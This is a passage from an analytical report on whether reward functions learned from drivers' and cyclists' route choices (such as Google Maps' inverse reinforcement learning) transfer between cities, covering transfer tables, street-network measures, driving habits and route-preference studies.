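If a driver turned left where the current reward favours going straight, step 6 raises the reward along the left-hand route and lowers it along the straight one.

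With an infinite horizon, this method is maximum entropy IRL, and horizons of 0 and 1 give two other established methods. A horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Accuracy is the share of trips in which the recommended route matches the driver's route exactly.

The new method was only slightly more accurate than maximum entropy IRL. In the nine metropolitan areas that the team used for development, it reached 50.30% and maximum entropy IRL 50.07%, both with a reward that combined the neural and per-segment forms. With the same reward, the horizon-0 method, which considers only the single best route, reached only 46.82%. The new method reached only 45.52% when it used the linear reward. Worldwide, the combined reward matched 49.58% of trips, against 42.83% for the hand-tuned baseline and 38.91% for the fastest route. Barnes describes the gain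 over the baseline, just under seven percentage points, as a relative improvement of 15.9%.

### Twenty transfers between five regions

The team tested each of five regional rewards on trips in the other four regions. The averages in this table exclude the zeros on the diagonal, where each reward is tested on trips from its own region.

| Reward learned in | Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse | Average |
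|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −5.4 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Nottingham | 0.4 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Strasbourg | 0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Average | −0.2 | −3.2 | −1.5 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −2.5 |

Eighteen of the 20 transfers lose accuracy. The mean loss is 2.5 points and the median 2.6, so a few bad cases do not explain the overall result. The other two transfers, the Nottingham and Strasbourg rewards tested in Barcelona, gain slightly. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The nine development areas had 360,000 validation trips, an average of 40,000 each. If the five regions here had similar numbers, an accuracy near 46% would have a standard error of about a quarter of a point. Chance could then explain changes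 of 0.1 to 0.4 points but not losses of 3 or more.

The zeros on the diagonal fit two readings. Each figure could be the difference from the local reward's accuracy on the same trips, which is the transfer gap, or from the imported reward's accuracy in its own city. The first reading is more natural, because the team use the drop to measure "the relative significance of local preferences". On the second, Barcelona's bad row and good column could just mean that drivers there are easier to predict.

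The unit is also unclear, because the label "% accuracy" could mean percentage points or a percentage of the local reward's accuracy. Starting from 46%, a loss of 2.5 would leave 43.5% in the first case and about 44.9% in the second. The second reading is probably right, since most of the percentages in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* are relative, including the headline gain.

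The difference matters because local learning adds little. In the nine development areas, the neural reward matched 46.26% of trips and the hand-tuned baseline 42.74%, a gain of 3.5 points. The average imported reward keeps about 1.0 of those points if the table is in points, or about 2.4 if it is in relative terms. These estimates are rough because only Nottingham and Syracuse are in both sets of regions, and the paper does not name the form of reward used in the table. An appendix implies that this reward had no per-segment parameters.

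Using the Barcelona reward in Syracuse looks harmful on either reading of the 9.1 loss, which would take the result to 37.2% or 42.1%. Both figures are below the hand-tuned baseline, so if the gains from local learning in Syracuse are close to average, Google would have done better there with no learning than with the Barcelona reward.

### Why the losses are so uneven

The Syracuse reward loses only 0.2 in Barcelona, while the Barcelona reward loses 9.1 in Syracuse. The harm from a wrong weight depends on the roads in the target region. If Barcelona's drivers rarely have to choose between, say, a motorway and a longer route on quiet roads, a poor estimate of that trade-off does little harm there, but it could do a lot in a region where drivers face that choice on most trips. A difference in taste between the two sets of drivers would not explain the asymmetry alone, because that difference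 is the same in both directions.

This fits the theory of features that move together, which predicts that a reward will transfer better if it was learned in a region with varied choices than in one where the same features always rise and fall together. If so, Syracuse has the most informative roads of the five regions and Barcelona the least, but this is a guess because the team did not measure how varied the choices were in each region. Another possibility is that local learning achieves little in Barcelona, in which case almost any sensible reward would do about as well there.

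Geography predicts the losses poorly. The Syracuse reward loses an average of 1.2 in the four European regions, while European rewards lose an average of 2.2 in one another's regions. Swapping rewards between Nottingham and Strasbourg gives the smallest combined loss, 1.1, even though British and French drivers keep to opposite sides of the road. Enschede and Strasbourg are much closer together, but swapping their rewards gives a combined loss of 7.1.

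Because the rewards in the table all started from values the engineers chose, training in a region with no unpaved roads leaves the unpaved-road penalty at its starting value, which is probably reasonable, rather than at zero. An imported reward therefore loses accuracy because it lacks useful local adjustments or because it brings adjustments that suit only its home region. In the worst transfer, the imported adjustments seem to have made the reward less accurate than the engineers' original values. Rewards learned from scratch might well transfer worse.

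The imported rewards also relied on some local data. Their central feature is predicted travel time, which Google estimates from each region's own traffic history. The test is zero-shot in the sense that the reward was not trained on local trips, but a company with no traffic data in the target city would have a harder task.

The team attributes the losses to local preferences, but Tran and colleagues point out that a learned reward can also reflect congestion and a platform's recommendations. Both could affect these results. The travel-time predictions are averages that ignore current traffic, so a regional reward may penalize a type of road because it is often congested when people drive. The trips also come from people following Google's navigation. If drivers usually accept the suggested route, trips everywhere will partly reflect the same hand-tuned baseline, which would make regions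 look more alike than they are.

### What five regions cannot show

The table's 20 results come from only five learned rewards, so they are not independent. The Barcelona reward accounts for 43% of the total loss, and the average without it is 1.8. Another sample of five regions could easily give a noticeably different average.

Four of the five regions are in western Europe and the other is in the United States. The worldwide system also covers cities such as Lagos, Karachi and Manila, where roads and traffic may differ from those in the five regions far more than the regions differ from one another. The benefit of local learning also varies widely, with the full reward improving on the baseline by 3% in Sydney and 43% in Kyoto. Using a reward learned elsewhere would sacrifice little in a city like Sydney, but could miss a large improvement in one like Kyoto. The transfer test included neither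 city.

An exact match is a strict standard when the average trip has 100 segments. A route that differs from the driver's by one side street counts as wrong, just like a route across the other side of town. The team also measured route overlap in their main experiments, but this table doesn't include it, so we can't tell whether the imported rewards led to small errors or large ones.

How often a reward's best route matches the driver's is also a weak guide to how well it predicts the way traffic divides between routes. In the development areas, where the rewards were learned, the per-segment reward alone matched 49.26% of trips, three percentage points more than the neural reward. But its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what drivers do, was 26.7, against 3.6 for the neural reward.

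A result in the paper's appendix shows how a new map could make maximum entropy predictions impossible. The route formula divides by a sum over all routes, including those with loops, and this sum is finite only if the weight of each route falls faster with length than the number of routes grows. Suppose each turn has a reward of −1, which multiplies a route's weight by exp(−1), or about 0.37. In a large network where every segment leads to two others, each extra turn doubles the number of routes, so their combined weight is multiplied by about 0.74. If every segment leads to three others, the combined weight is multiplied by about 1.10 with each turn, and the sum is infinite. A reward that gives valid route probabilities in the first city would therefore fail to give any in the second. A planner would still work in both cities because it only finds the route with the highest total reward.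 Receding horizon inverse planning also avoids the problem because it includes only a limited number of random turns.

### The part of the reward that belongs to one map

The development areas show how much of the gain from learning could leave a city even in the best case.

| Reward | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.34% | 45.06% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.74% | 44.75% |
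| Neural | 46.26% | 50.00% |
| Per-segment | 49.26% | 54.08% |
| Neural plus per-segment | 50.30% | 55.64% |

For cars, the neural reward adds 3.5 points to the baseline and the per-segment parameters add another 4.0, so 53% of the total gain comes from parameters that have no meaning on another map. For mopeds and other two-wheelers the figure is 52%. The split depends on the order in which the parts are added. If the per-segment reward is added first, it adds 6.5 points for cars and the neural network then adds only 1.0, so evidently either part can capture some of the same driver preferences. The first order is more relevant to transfer because it starts with the part a company could take to a new city.

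Even a neural reward that transferred perfectly would therefore fall 4 points short of the best local system, and the average transfer loss would widen that gap. Local learning adds 7.6 points in total. An imported reward would keep about 1.0 of those points if the transfer table's figures are in points, or 2.4 if they are relative.

The clearest example of a per-segment correction is a Nottingham road that Google's map wrongly marked as private because it has a large gate. The baseline penalized the road heavily and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road because the gate is almost never closed, so training gave the segment a large positive reward that offset the penalty. A feature-based reward could have corrected this only by reducing the penalty on every private road in the region, which would have sent drivers towards gates that are closed.

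The paper gives two similar cases, which the team found by looking for the largest per-segment values in each region. In Spokane, Washington, the map showed a road as open although flexible posts blocked it, and the learned per-segment reward there was large and negative. In Syracuse, the reward corrected for a road that is closed only occasionally, where the alternative was a detour on back roads and through parking lots.

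These corrections have little to do with drivers' preferences. Drivers in any city would rather go through an open gate than around it. If Google corrected its map, the extra parameter would be unnecessary, even though drivers' preferences had not changed. Part of the gain that cannot transfer is therefore local knowledge about the road network, which surveyors or better map data could in principle provide for a new city. The paper does not estimate how large that part is. Other per-segment values may reflect things no survey would record, such as a junction that local people find unpleasant.

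In an appendix, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* considers training in one small region and using the learned reward worldwide, which would have taken far less processor time than the 1.4 years needed for the global model. The team rejected this because it would rule out the per-segment parameters, and because the transfer table suggested that the other forms of reward would lose accuracy too. Both are good reasons for a company that already has trips from everywhere. But a company with no trips in the target city must choose between an imported reward and a hand-tuned one, and the imported reward still seems slightly better on average.

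### New destinations in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang tested their models on new destinations in Shanghai but kept the same streets. Their data came from 10,609 taxis over six days in April 2015. After filtering, they had 24,470 trips to 664 destinations, and they trained each model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips.

With only 100 training trips, the reward-learning model predicted routes to new destinations better than the traditional route-choice models. Its lead grew with 1,000 trips and changed little after that. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy each recorded turn, did much worse than reward learning with 100 or 1,000 trips but about as well with 10,000. Reward learning's advantage with little data is encouraging for a city with few recorded trips, although this experiment trained and tested the models on the same streets.

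The model can handle new destinations fairly easily because its inputs describe a destination by the length of the shortest path to it, the number of turns on that path and the types of road along it. A destination that never appeared in training therefore has much the same inputs as others at a similar distance. The remaining distance was by far the most influential feature in the learned reward. The road network totals only about 140 km, so trips across a whole city would often start farther from the destination than any trip in the training data, and a neural network's output can be unreliable at such distances.

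Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together, and Zhao and Liang took their predictions from the policy. They did not transfer the reward alone and compute new behaviour from it, which further complicates using these results as evidence about rewards. Their test shows that a policy trained alongside a learned reward can work for new destinations. In another city, either the policy or the reward could fail while the other worked.

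Zhao and Liang came closer to testing a new map in an example where they closed one road. They recalculated the features for the altered network and ran the trained models without retraining them. The predicted detours looked reasonable, but the example covered only one origin and destination, and there were no recorded trips with the road closed to compare with the predictions. They leave new networks and "entirely new cities" to future research, and say that success there will depend on how a model represents the network and which features it uses.

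### The verdict of a 2026 review

Tran and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, conclude that evidence for transfer across networks "remains limited". They say Zhao and Liang's results on new destinations do not prove that the reward would stay the same in another city. They classify the Google work as emerging evidence because they cite the 2023 preprint and Google's evaluation is proprietary. They also list a 2024 study by Song and colleagues that tested whether rewards learned from mobile phone signals transfer, but it concerned daily activities and travel, not choice of roads.

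The review's summary of the Google paper does not mention the out-of-region test, and a version of the paper has since appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Both points make the evidence somewhat better than the review suggests. But "limited" is still a fair description of one table from one company, especially since Google cannot release the trips for privacy reasons, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test. The table shows losses in nearly every case, which is mostly evidence against transfer.

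Tran and colleagues want researchers to hold out complete networks and to set the standard for success before the test. They warn that random splits of trips can put the same traveller, destination or nearby roads in both the training and test data. Google split its trips by date, so the training and test sets cover the same roads and probably many of the same commuters. A local reward could therefore have an advantage over an imported one, because it has in effect already trained on some of the test routes. The advantage is probably small for a feature-based reward with few parameters and larger for the per-segment reward.

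Neither Google nor Zhao and Liang learned a single reward from many cities and tested it in a city they had left out. The Google team considered sharing parameters between regions, but expected little benefit because they had plenty of trips and the rewards for larger regions were no more accurate than those for smaller ones. An earlier version of *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* adds that shared parameters would make the regions depend on one another during training. These arguments apply to regions that already have their own data. For a city without any, a reward learned from many cities would be a more natural candidate than one from Barcelona or Syracuse alone, because several road networks can resolve trade-offs that a single network leaves ambiguous.

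## How street networks, driving habits and route preferences differ between cities

Google's transfer table shows that reward functions usually lose accuracy when moved to another city, but it can't show whether the losses come from different roads, traffic or preferences. Researchers have measured each of these in several cities, mostly for purposes unrelated to learned rewards. Street networks clearly differ a lot. Differences in driving habits and route preferences are harder to establish, because roads affect how people drive and which routes they can choose.

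### Street networks

Boeing (2018), in *Urban Spatial Order*, measured how grid-like the streets are in 100 cities. He took the compass bearing of every street segment, in both directions, and sorted the bearings into 36 bins of 10 degrees each. Orientation entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −(sum over the bins of p × ln p)

where p is the share of bearings in a bin. If streets run equally in every direction, H is ln 36, or 3.584. In a perfect grid a quarter of the bearings fall in each of four bins, so H is ln 4, or 1.386. Boeing converts this to a score for orientation-order, which is 1 for a perfect grid and 0 for streets that run equally in all directions:

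φ = 1 − ((H − 1.386) / (3.584 − 1.386))²

The last three columns below give the share of network nodes (junctions and dead ends) that are four-way junctions, the share that are dead ends, and the median length of a street segment.

| City | Entropy H | Order φ | Four-way | Dead ends | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2.083 | 0.899 | 51% | 7% | 105 m |
| Portland | 2.632 | 0.679 | 33% | 15% | 82 m |
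| Las Vegas | 2.874 | 0.542 | 17% | 23% | 86 m |
| Washington | 3.121 | 0.377 | 37% | 7% | 100 m |
| San Francisco | 3.253 | 0.278 | 45% | 9% | 94 m |
| Buenos Aires | 3.411 | 0.151 | 58% | 3% | 105 m |
| Shanghai | 3.447 | 0.121 | 32% | 16% | 233 m |
| Barcelona | 3.462 | 0.108 | 30% | 8% | 78 m |
| Boston | 3.554 | 0.026 | 21% | 14% | 77 m |
| Pittsburgh | 3.564 | 0.018 | 23% | 17% | 94 m |
| Singapore | 3.578 | 0.005 | 22% | 11% | 65 m |

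Chicago is the most grid-like of the 100 cities. Boston has grids in some neighbourhoods, but they don't line up with one another, and its other streets wind. The average φ is 0.427 in the American and Canadian cities and 0.033 in the European ones, so a reward function learned on one side of the Atlantic and used on the other will usually be applied to a very different kind of network.

Entropy alone can mislead because most routing rewards ignore compass direction. Buenos Aires has a φ of only 0.151 because its several grids lie at different angles, yet it has the straightest streets and the highest share of four-way junctions in the sample. A driver there faces much the same choices as in Chicago. Across all 100 cities, φ correlates at 0.63 with the share of four-way junctions and at −0.38 with the share of dead ends, so φ is a useful but rough guide to the choices a network offers.

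A learned reward depends on which features of a route can vary independently. Suppose a destination is three blocks east and four blocks north on a perfect grid. There are 35 routes that never head away from it, and all of them are seven blocks long and pass six junctions. If the streets are otherwise alike, the routes differ only in their turns, from one to six. Drivers' choices among these routes can show a dislike of turning, but not how drivers weigh distance or junctions. A detour adds distance and junctions in a fixed proportion, so it leaves the same ambiguity as the earlier example of a regular grid.

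The numbers of left and right turns are also correlated. A driver heading north and east has to alternate between them, so the two counts never differ by more than one. In *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC*, Qian, Yin and colleagues (2026) found left and right turns so highly correlated in shared electric bike trips that they merged them into one count. Their model therefore can't show whether riders dislike left turns more than right turns, even if the difference would affect the best route in another city.

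At the median segment lengths in Boeing's figures, the Pittsburgh taxi model's penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment would add about 15 seconds per kilometre in Pittsburgh, 28 in Tokyo and 6 in Shanghai.

Of the five regions in Google's transfer test, only Barcelona is in Boeing's sample. Barcelona has the second-highest share of four-way junctions among the European cities in that sample, after Athens. This is consistent with the guess that Barcelona's reward transferred badly because its roads offer less varied choices. The evidence is weak, though, because Boeing measured the municipality, while Google's regions are at least as large as a metropolitan area.

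An engineer could now make this kind of comparison for almost any target city. *Urban Science Beyond Samples* (Boeing, 2026) provides street networks for 10,351 urban areas in 189 countries, along with indicators such as orientation entropy, segment lengths, dead ends and street steepness. The indicators are citywide averages, so they can suggest that two cities differ but can't replace the route-by-route check described earlier.

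### Rules of the road and driving habits

Engineers can look up some differences between cities, such as which side of the road people drive on. Drivers in Singapore keep to the left, so right turns cross oncoming traffic there, whereas left turns do in the United States. A penalty on left turns learned in the United States would therefore apply to the wrong turns in Singapore, but a penalty on turns across oncoming traffic would still make sense. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mirrors the recorded scenes from Singapore so that traffic keeps to the right, as in the other cities. Without such a correction, the effect can be large. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that a planner trained in Las Vegas did worst in Singapore and attributes this to left-hand traffic.

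Rules on turning at red lights also affect the learned reward function. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. Where it is legal, drivers may favour right turns partly because they wait less. If the reward function has no separate feature for waiting time, it will place a higher value on right turns, even in cities where that advantage doesn't exist. Yielding to pedestrians is harder to handle because traffic law establishes the duty to yield but doesn't show how often drivers comply, which has to be measured locally.

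Other driving habits are not written in any traffic code. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a large public dataset of drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It describes a local order of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh, frequent double parking in Boston, and crowded casino pick-up points in Las Vegas. A reward function that makes a vehicle wait behind stopped cars may work well on other streets but leave it stuck for a long time behind a double-parked car in Boston.

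To compare driving habits fairly, researchers need similar roads with the same rules. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, looked for such sites and filmed traffic at them, mostly from drones. The sites include one roundabout each in the United States, Germany and China where entering vehicles must yield to those already inside, and merges in Germany and China where drivers from two lanes are supposed to take turns.

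Zhan and colleagues measure interaction mainly by comparing when two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross or join. They divide each vehicle's distance to that point by its speed and take the difference between the two times. If one car is 20 metres away at 10 metres per second and the other is 45 metres away at 15 metres per second, they would arrive after two and three seconds, a difference of one second. The pair counts as interacting if the smallest difference is three seconds or less. For vehicles that have to stop, a wait of more than three seconds counts as an interaction. By these rules the dataset has 13,375 interacting pairs.

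These figures describe the amount of interaction at each site, not how large a gap drivers in each country will accept. The sites also differ too much for an easy comparison. The recordings contain about 24 vehicles a minute at the American roundabout, 20 at the German one and 9 at the Chinese one. Drivers in heavier traffic see fewer large gaps and may settle for smaller ones after a long wait. If the American drivers accepted smaller gaps, the cause could be the traffic rather than a national habit.

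The examples of risky driving that Zhan and colleagues give point to local conditions at least as much as to the remarkable differences in driving culture they describe. All four manoeuvres they illustrate, one of which ended in a slight collision, took place at two busy American sites. They attribute aggressive driving at such sites to drivers who have waited for minutes while others queue behind them and sometimes honk, and a driver from a calmer city might well react the same way.

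*StylePredict* (2020) compares the mix of driving styles in recordings from four countries. It finds that the mix is even in India, while in the United States it is weighted towards styles that concern speed along the lane. But the method detects styles better in some recordings than in others. For weaving, its timing differed from a human expert's by 0.06 seconds in the Indian data and 1.28 seconds in the data from Singapore. The recordings also came from separate datasets, so part of the difference in styles could come from the roads filmed or the method.

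### Car-following in four cities

In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) give the most direct numbers for individual cities. They used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver accelerates and brakes behind another car. For each city in the nuPlan data, they tried many combinations of the formula's parameters and kept the one that held simulated cars closest to the recorded positions.

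The minimum gap is the distance a driver keeps when stationary. At a steady speed, a driver aims for a gap of roughly the minimum gap plus the speed times the headway time. The last column shows this gap at 5 metres per second.

| City | Minimum gap | Headway time | Maximum acceleration | Maximum deceleration | Gap at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 4.5 m |
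| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 8.5 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 10.0 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 3.5 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that drivers in Boston and Las Vegas tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh and Singapore. The fitted values support this for Las Vegas but not really for Boston. Boston's minimum gap is half of Pittsburgh's, but its headway time is three times as long, so the simulated Boston driver follows more closely than the Pittsburgh driver only below 1 metre per second, when traffic has almost stopped. At 5 metres per second, the Boston driver leaves nearly twice as much room.

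The recordings show a smaller average gap in Boston than in Pittsburgh, but this is the distance from the vehicle that collected the data to the car in front of it, so it partly reflects how that vehicle's driver behaved. The fitted parameters have the same kind of ambiguity as learned rewards. A longer headway time can make up for a smaller minimum gap, so a search for the best overall match may settle on one combination when another would fit almost as well.

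Driving behaviour also varies a lot within each city. Vasudevan and colleagues fitted the parameters to each recording separately and grouped the results. Planning worked best with 16 groups, though the recordings came from only four cities. A planner that predicted which group applied scored 95.35 out of 100, against 95.13 for one that used the four city models, and it scored almost as well when they left a city out of training. The gain is tiny, but the results suggest that cities share most kinds of driving and differ in how often each occurs.

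These parameters describe how other cars drive, not the automated vehicle's reward. If drivers in the target city leave smaller gaps, the vehicle's predictions of their behavior have to change before anyone can tell whether its reward is wrong. A reward that balances progress against collision risk could be right in both cities and still produce timid driving in one, because the vehicle predicts larger gaps than drivers there leave.

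### Why only ratios of preferences are comparable

Route-choice researchers usually fit a logit model, which gives each route a utility (a score like a total reward) and adds random noise for everything the model leaves out. The traveller takes the route with the highest sum. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the noise as π²/(6μ²), where μ is a scale parameter, so halving μ from 1 to 0.5 raises the variance from about 1.6 to about 6.6.

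Each coefficient estimated from trips is a true preference weight multiplied by μ, and the two can't be separated using trips alone. When drivers choose less consistently, μ is smaller and every coefficient shrinks, as in the earlier example of drivers from two cities. Dividing one coefficient by another removes μ.

The difference in scale can be large. In an example for its choice-modelling software, the Swiss technical university EPFL (2016) fitted one set of time and cost preferences to travellers choosing between modes of transport, but used two scale parameters, fixing one at 1 and estimating the other at 4.18. If we modelled the data for each scale parameter separately and ignored scale, we would expect one set of coefficients to be about four times as large as the other, even with the same preferences.

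The full model in the Washington e-bike study has a coefficient of −0.48 for each kilometre and −0.28 for each turn. Since 0.28 / 0.48 is 0.58, riders behave as if avoiding one turn were worth 580 extra metres. If riders in another city made the same trade-off but μ were half as large, the coefficients would be −0.24 and −0.14, and a turn would still be equivalent to 580 metres.

This ratio is hard to believe, since the average observed route is only 1.46 kilometres long and has almost ten turns. One reason is the uncertainty in the length coefficient. Its 95% range runs from about −0.79 to −0.17, so a turn could be equivalent to anything from 350 metres to 1.7 kilometres of extra distance. Dividing by the length coefficient removes the scale, but the result is unreliable if that coefficient is close to zero.

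Ratios can also differ between cities because of the routes that researchers assume riders rejected. Qian and colleagues compared each chosen route with routes that other riders took and with the shortest path on the walking network. The shortest paths were only 70 metres shorter on average but had about 15 turns, and more of their length was on crossings and footpaths. Riders may never have considered these paths, in which case the model overestimates how much they dislike turning. Tran and colleagues warn that estimates can be wrong if the analysis does not account for how researchers generated the alternatives. Ratios from two cities are therefore comparable only if the lists of alternatives are too.

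For drivers, the most familiar ratio is the value of travel time, which is the coefficient on minutes divided by the coefficient on money. Coefficients of −0.10 per minute and −0.40 per dollar would make a minute worth 25 cents, or $15 an hour. A reward function that includes tolls keeps the same value of time when it is used in another city. If that city is poorer, drivers who dislike delay just as much might still avoid a toll that drivers in the first city would pay, because a dollar matters more to them.

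### Cyclists in different cities

Cyclists in most cities prefer short routes with good cycling facilities, but findings differ on which facilities matter. *How Infrastructure and Streetscape Shape E-Scooter Route Choice* (Qian, Lyu et al., 2026) summarizes some of the results. In Portland, off-street paths and quiet streets designed for bicycles have especially strong effects. In Copenhagen, protected lanes on major roads bring some of the largest benefits, while painted lanes are not enough on large roads. In Zurich, some types of rider prefer cycle lanes and others prefer cycle paths.

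These studies used different models and definitions, so the differences between their results are weak evidence about the cities. A comparison by one team is more useful. *Road environments and bicyclist route choice* (Fitch-Polse and Handy, 2020) studied cyclists in San Francisco and in Davis, a small Californian university city. Riders in both cities strongly preferred bike lanes. San Francisco riders preferred protected lanes even more and made considerable detours to use them, while Davis riders kept to routes about as long as the shortest one.

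Davis riders may appear less willing to make detours because of their trips and streets rather than their preferences. They were students and staff on their way to campus, whereas the San Francisco trips had many purposes and destinations. Davis is also among the most bicycle-friendly places in the United States. If the shortest route already has a good lane, a rider has no reason to make a detour, so a model can't learn how long a detour that rider would accept.

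Fitch-Polse and Handy also found large differences between people within each city, so they question the use of average trade-offs. Suppose half the riders would accept a 40% longer route to use a protected lane and the other half would accept no detour. The average of 20% describes neither group. Averaging would also make two cities with the same two kinds of riders look different if one had more cautious riders.

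The findings for e-bikes conflict more clearly. Qian and colleagues cite work from Dublin that stresses protected space, but work from Melbourne found no significant preference for it. E-bike riders in Helsinki were relatively insensitive to the type of facility, and those in Flanders were more willing than ordinary cyclists to share the road with traffic. In Washington, protected lanes on major roads had the largest positive coefficient of any infrastructure type.

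Results from studies of a single city can conflict as much as results from different cities. On Washington's major roads, e-scooter riders showed a significant preference only for protected lanes, whereas e-bike riders also favoured painted lanes and lanes with only shared-use markings. Visible buildings made a route more attractive to e-scooter riders and less attractive to e-bike riders. The scooter trips date from 2019 and the e-bike trips from 2023, and the two models were built differently, so not all of these differences come from the riders. Because two studies of the same city can differ this much, a similar difference between studies of two cities is weak evidence that preferences depend on where people live.

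In San Francisco, bike lanes grew by 45% and lanes with shared-use markings by 178% while an app was recording cyclists' routes. Fitch, Thigpen and colleagues found that conventional and buffered lanes were more likely than shared-use markings to make cyclists change route. Because the network changed within one city, this is better evidence of a preference than a comparison of two cities, although the people using the app may have changed as well.

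### Pedestrians in Boston and San Francisco

The best evidence that people in different cities share route preferences comes from pedestrians. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco, which have very different streets. Most of the walks differed substantially from the routes Google Maps suggested, so navigation software probably influenced them less than it influenced the trips in Google's own data.

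Researchers compared two models of how people choose walking routes. In one, walkers try to minimize distance but randomly misjudge the length of each street. In the other, they try to minimize the total of each street's length multiplied by the angle between the street and the straight line to the destination, again with random error. In one example, the shortest route was 935 metres, but the walker took one of 938 metres that pointed more directly at the destination. The direction-based total was 400 for the chosen route and 516 for the shortest.

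People also tended to take different routes in the two directions between the same places. A model based on distance alone can't explain this, because a street is equally long both ways. The direction-based model can, because the angles change when the origin and destination swap. In that model, a street's appeal depends on where the walker is going, but the reward can still be computed on any map.

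The direction-based model fitted better than the distance model in both cities, and by similar amounts at each distance. It gave a higher probability to 68% of walks between points 150 metres apart, and to 53% at one kilometre. The random error was also almost the same size, at 0.44 in Boston and 0.42 in San Francisco. That is encouraging for transfer, because a reward must have the right scale as well as the right ratios to predict how people divide between routes.

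Matching error sizes don't show that a model describes how people choose, however. The distance model's values also nearly agree, at 1.06 and 1.10, although it is the worse model in both places. Both cities are also in the United States, and the walkers all used the same tracking app. Bongiorno and colleagues fitted the parameters separately in each city and did not use Boston's values to predict walks in San Francisco. Given how close the values are, doing so would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly.

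### The same tastes can give different coefficients

Leaving features out of a model can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In the Washington e-bike study, a model with only trip characteristics and slopes gave route length a coefficient of +0.64, which would mean riders preferred longer routes. When road types and cycling facilities were added, the coefficient for the same riders and trips became −0.46.

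This is probably because longer routes often had better facilities. Suppose riders everywhere lose 0.5 in reward for each extra kilometre and gain 1.1 if the route has a protected lane. In one city, every one-kilometre detour leads to such a lane, so a detour is worth 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. In another city no detour does, so each is worth −0.5. A model that doesn't record lanes would make riders appear to like distance in the first city and dislike it in the second. Using the first city's reward in the second would send riders on long detours that don't lead to protected lanes.

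The mix of roads can have a similar effect even when the model includes every lane. In Washington, a protected lane on a major road has a coefficient of 2.71 and a major road with no lane has −1.43, so the lane adds 4.14. On minor roads the coefficients are 2.01 and −0.26, so the lane adds only 2.27. Even if these values held in every city, a model that didn't separate major from minor roads would estimate an average of about 3.8 where 80% of protected lanes are on major roads and 2.6 where only 20% are. Riders in the first city would seem to value protection over 40% more than riders in the second.

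Many trips also contain little information about preferences. Jouve, Rochet and Salifou (2025), in *Cyclists route choice modeling from trip duration data in urban areas*, studied 3.8 million bike-share trips between 10,901 pairs of stations in Toulouse. For 38% of the pairs, the trip times were consistent with a single dominant behaviour. In about 90% of those cases, the fastest route on the map was also the shortest. Riders who minimize time and riders who minimize distance would take the same route, so no number of these trips would reveal which they care about. Estimates would be less reliable in cities with a larger share of these trips, and some apparent differences in taste between cities would be noise.

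### How much people's preferences have in common

These studies suggest that people in different cities like and dislike many of the same things, but to different degrees. Cyclists generally prefer short routes and facilities that separate them from traffic, and pedestrians in two very different street networks choose routes by almost the same rule. People within each city also differ widely, which weakens the case that each city has its own distinct preferences. If cities differ mainly in their mix of the same kinds of people, a reward function that can represent several kinds of traveller may transfer better than one fitted to the average traveller.

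A route planner must account for how strong cyclists' preferences are, as well as their direction. Cyclists in two cities may both like protected lanes, but the right detour to reach one could be 100 metres in one city and 500 metres in the other. The evidence on the strength of preferences is much weaker than the evidence on their direction, because the studies measure facilities differently and offer riders different alternatives. Some of the variation in their results surely reflects real differences between cities, since incomes, traffic and the kinds of people who cycle all vary, but none of the comparisons isolates how much.

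A better comparison would pool trips from several cities, define every feature the same way and generate the alternative routes by the same method. Researchers could fit one model in which the cities share preference weights but each has its own scale, and another in which the weights can also differ. If the second model predicted new trips no better, the simplest conclusion would be that the cities share the preferences the model can measure. If it predicted them better, the cause might be a difference in taste or in something missing from the map, such as shade, crime or road surface. Adding those features one at a time and checking whether the cities' weights move closer together would help distinguish between these explanations.

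## Driving systems trained in one city and tested in another

Researchers can test how a driving system handles a new city by leaving that city out of its training data. Most of these experiments use planners, which choose a vehicle's path for the next few seconds. Nearly all the planners learn by imitation and have no separate reward function, so a worse score in the new city reflects a failure in the policy, the perception system or the map. Some experiments remove one of these sources of failure at a time, which makes it clearer which failures a reward function could cause.

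### Why the usual test hides the problem

The public dataset nuScenes contains drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, with camera images, lane maps and a labelled 3D box around each road user. Its standard training set has 28,130 samples, 12,435 of them from Singapore, and its test samples also come from both cities. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this split does not test how well a planner drives in an unfamiliar city. The larger nuPlan dataset adds a simulator but has the same weakness, because its usual validation scenarios come from the same four cities as its training data.

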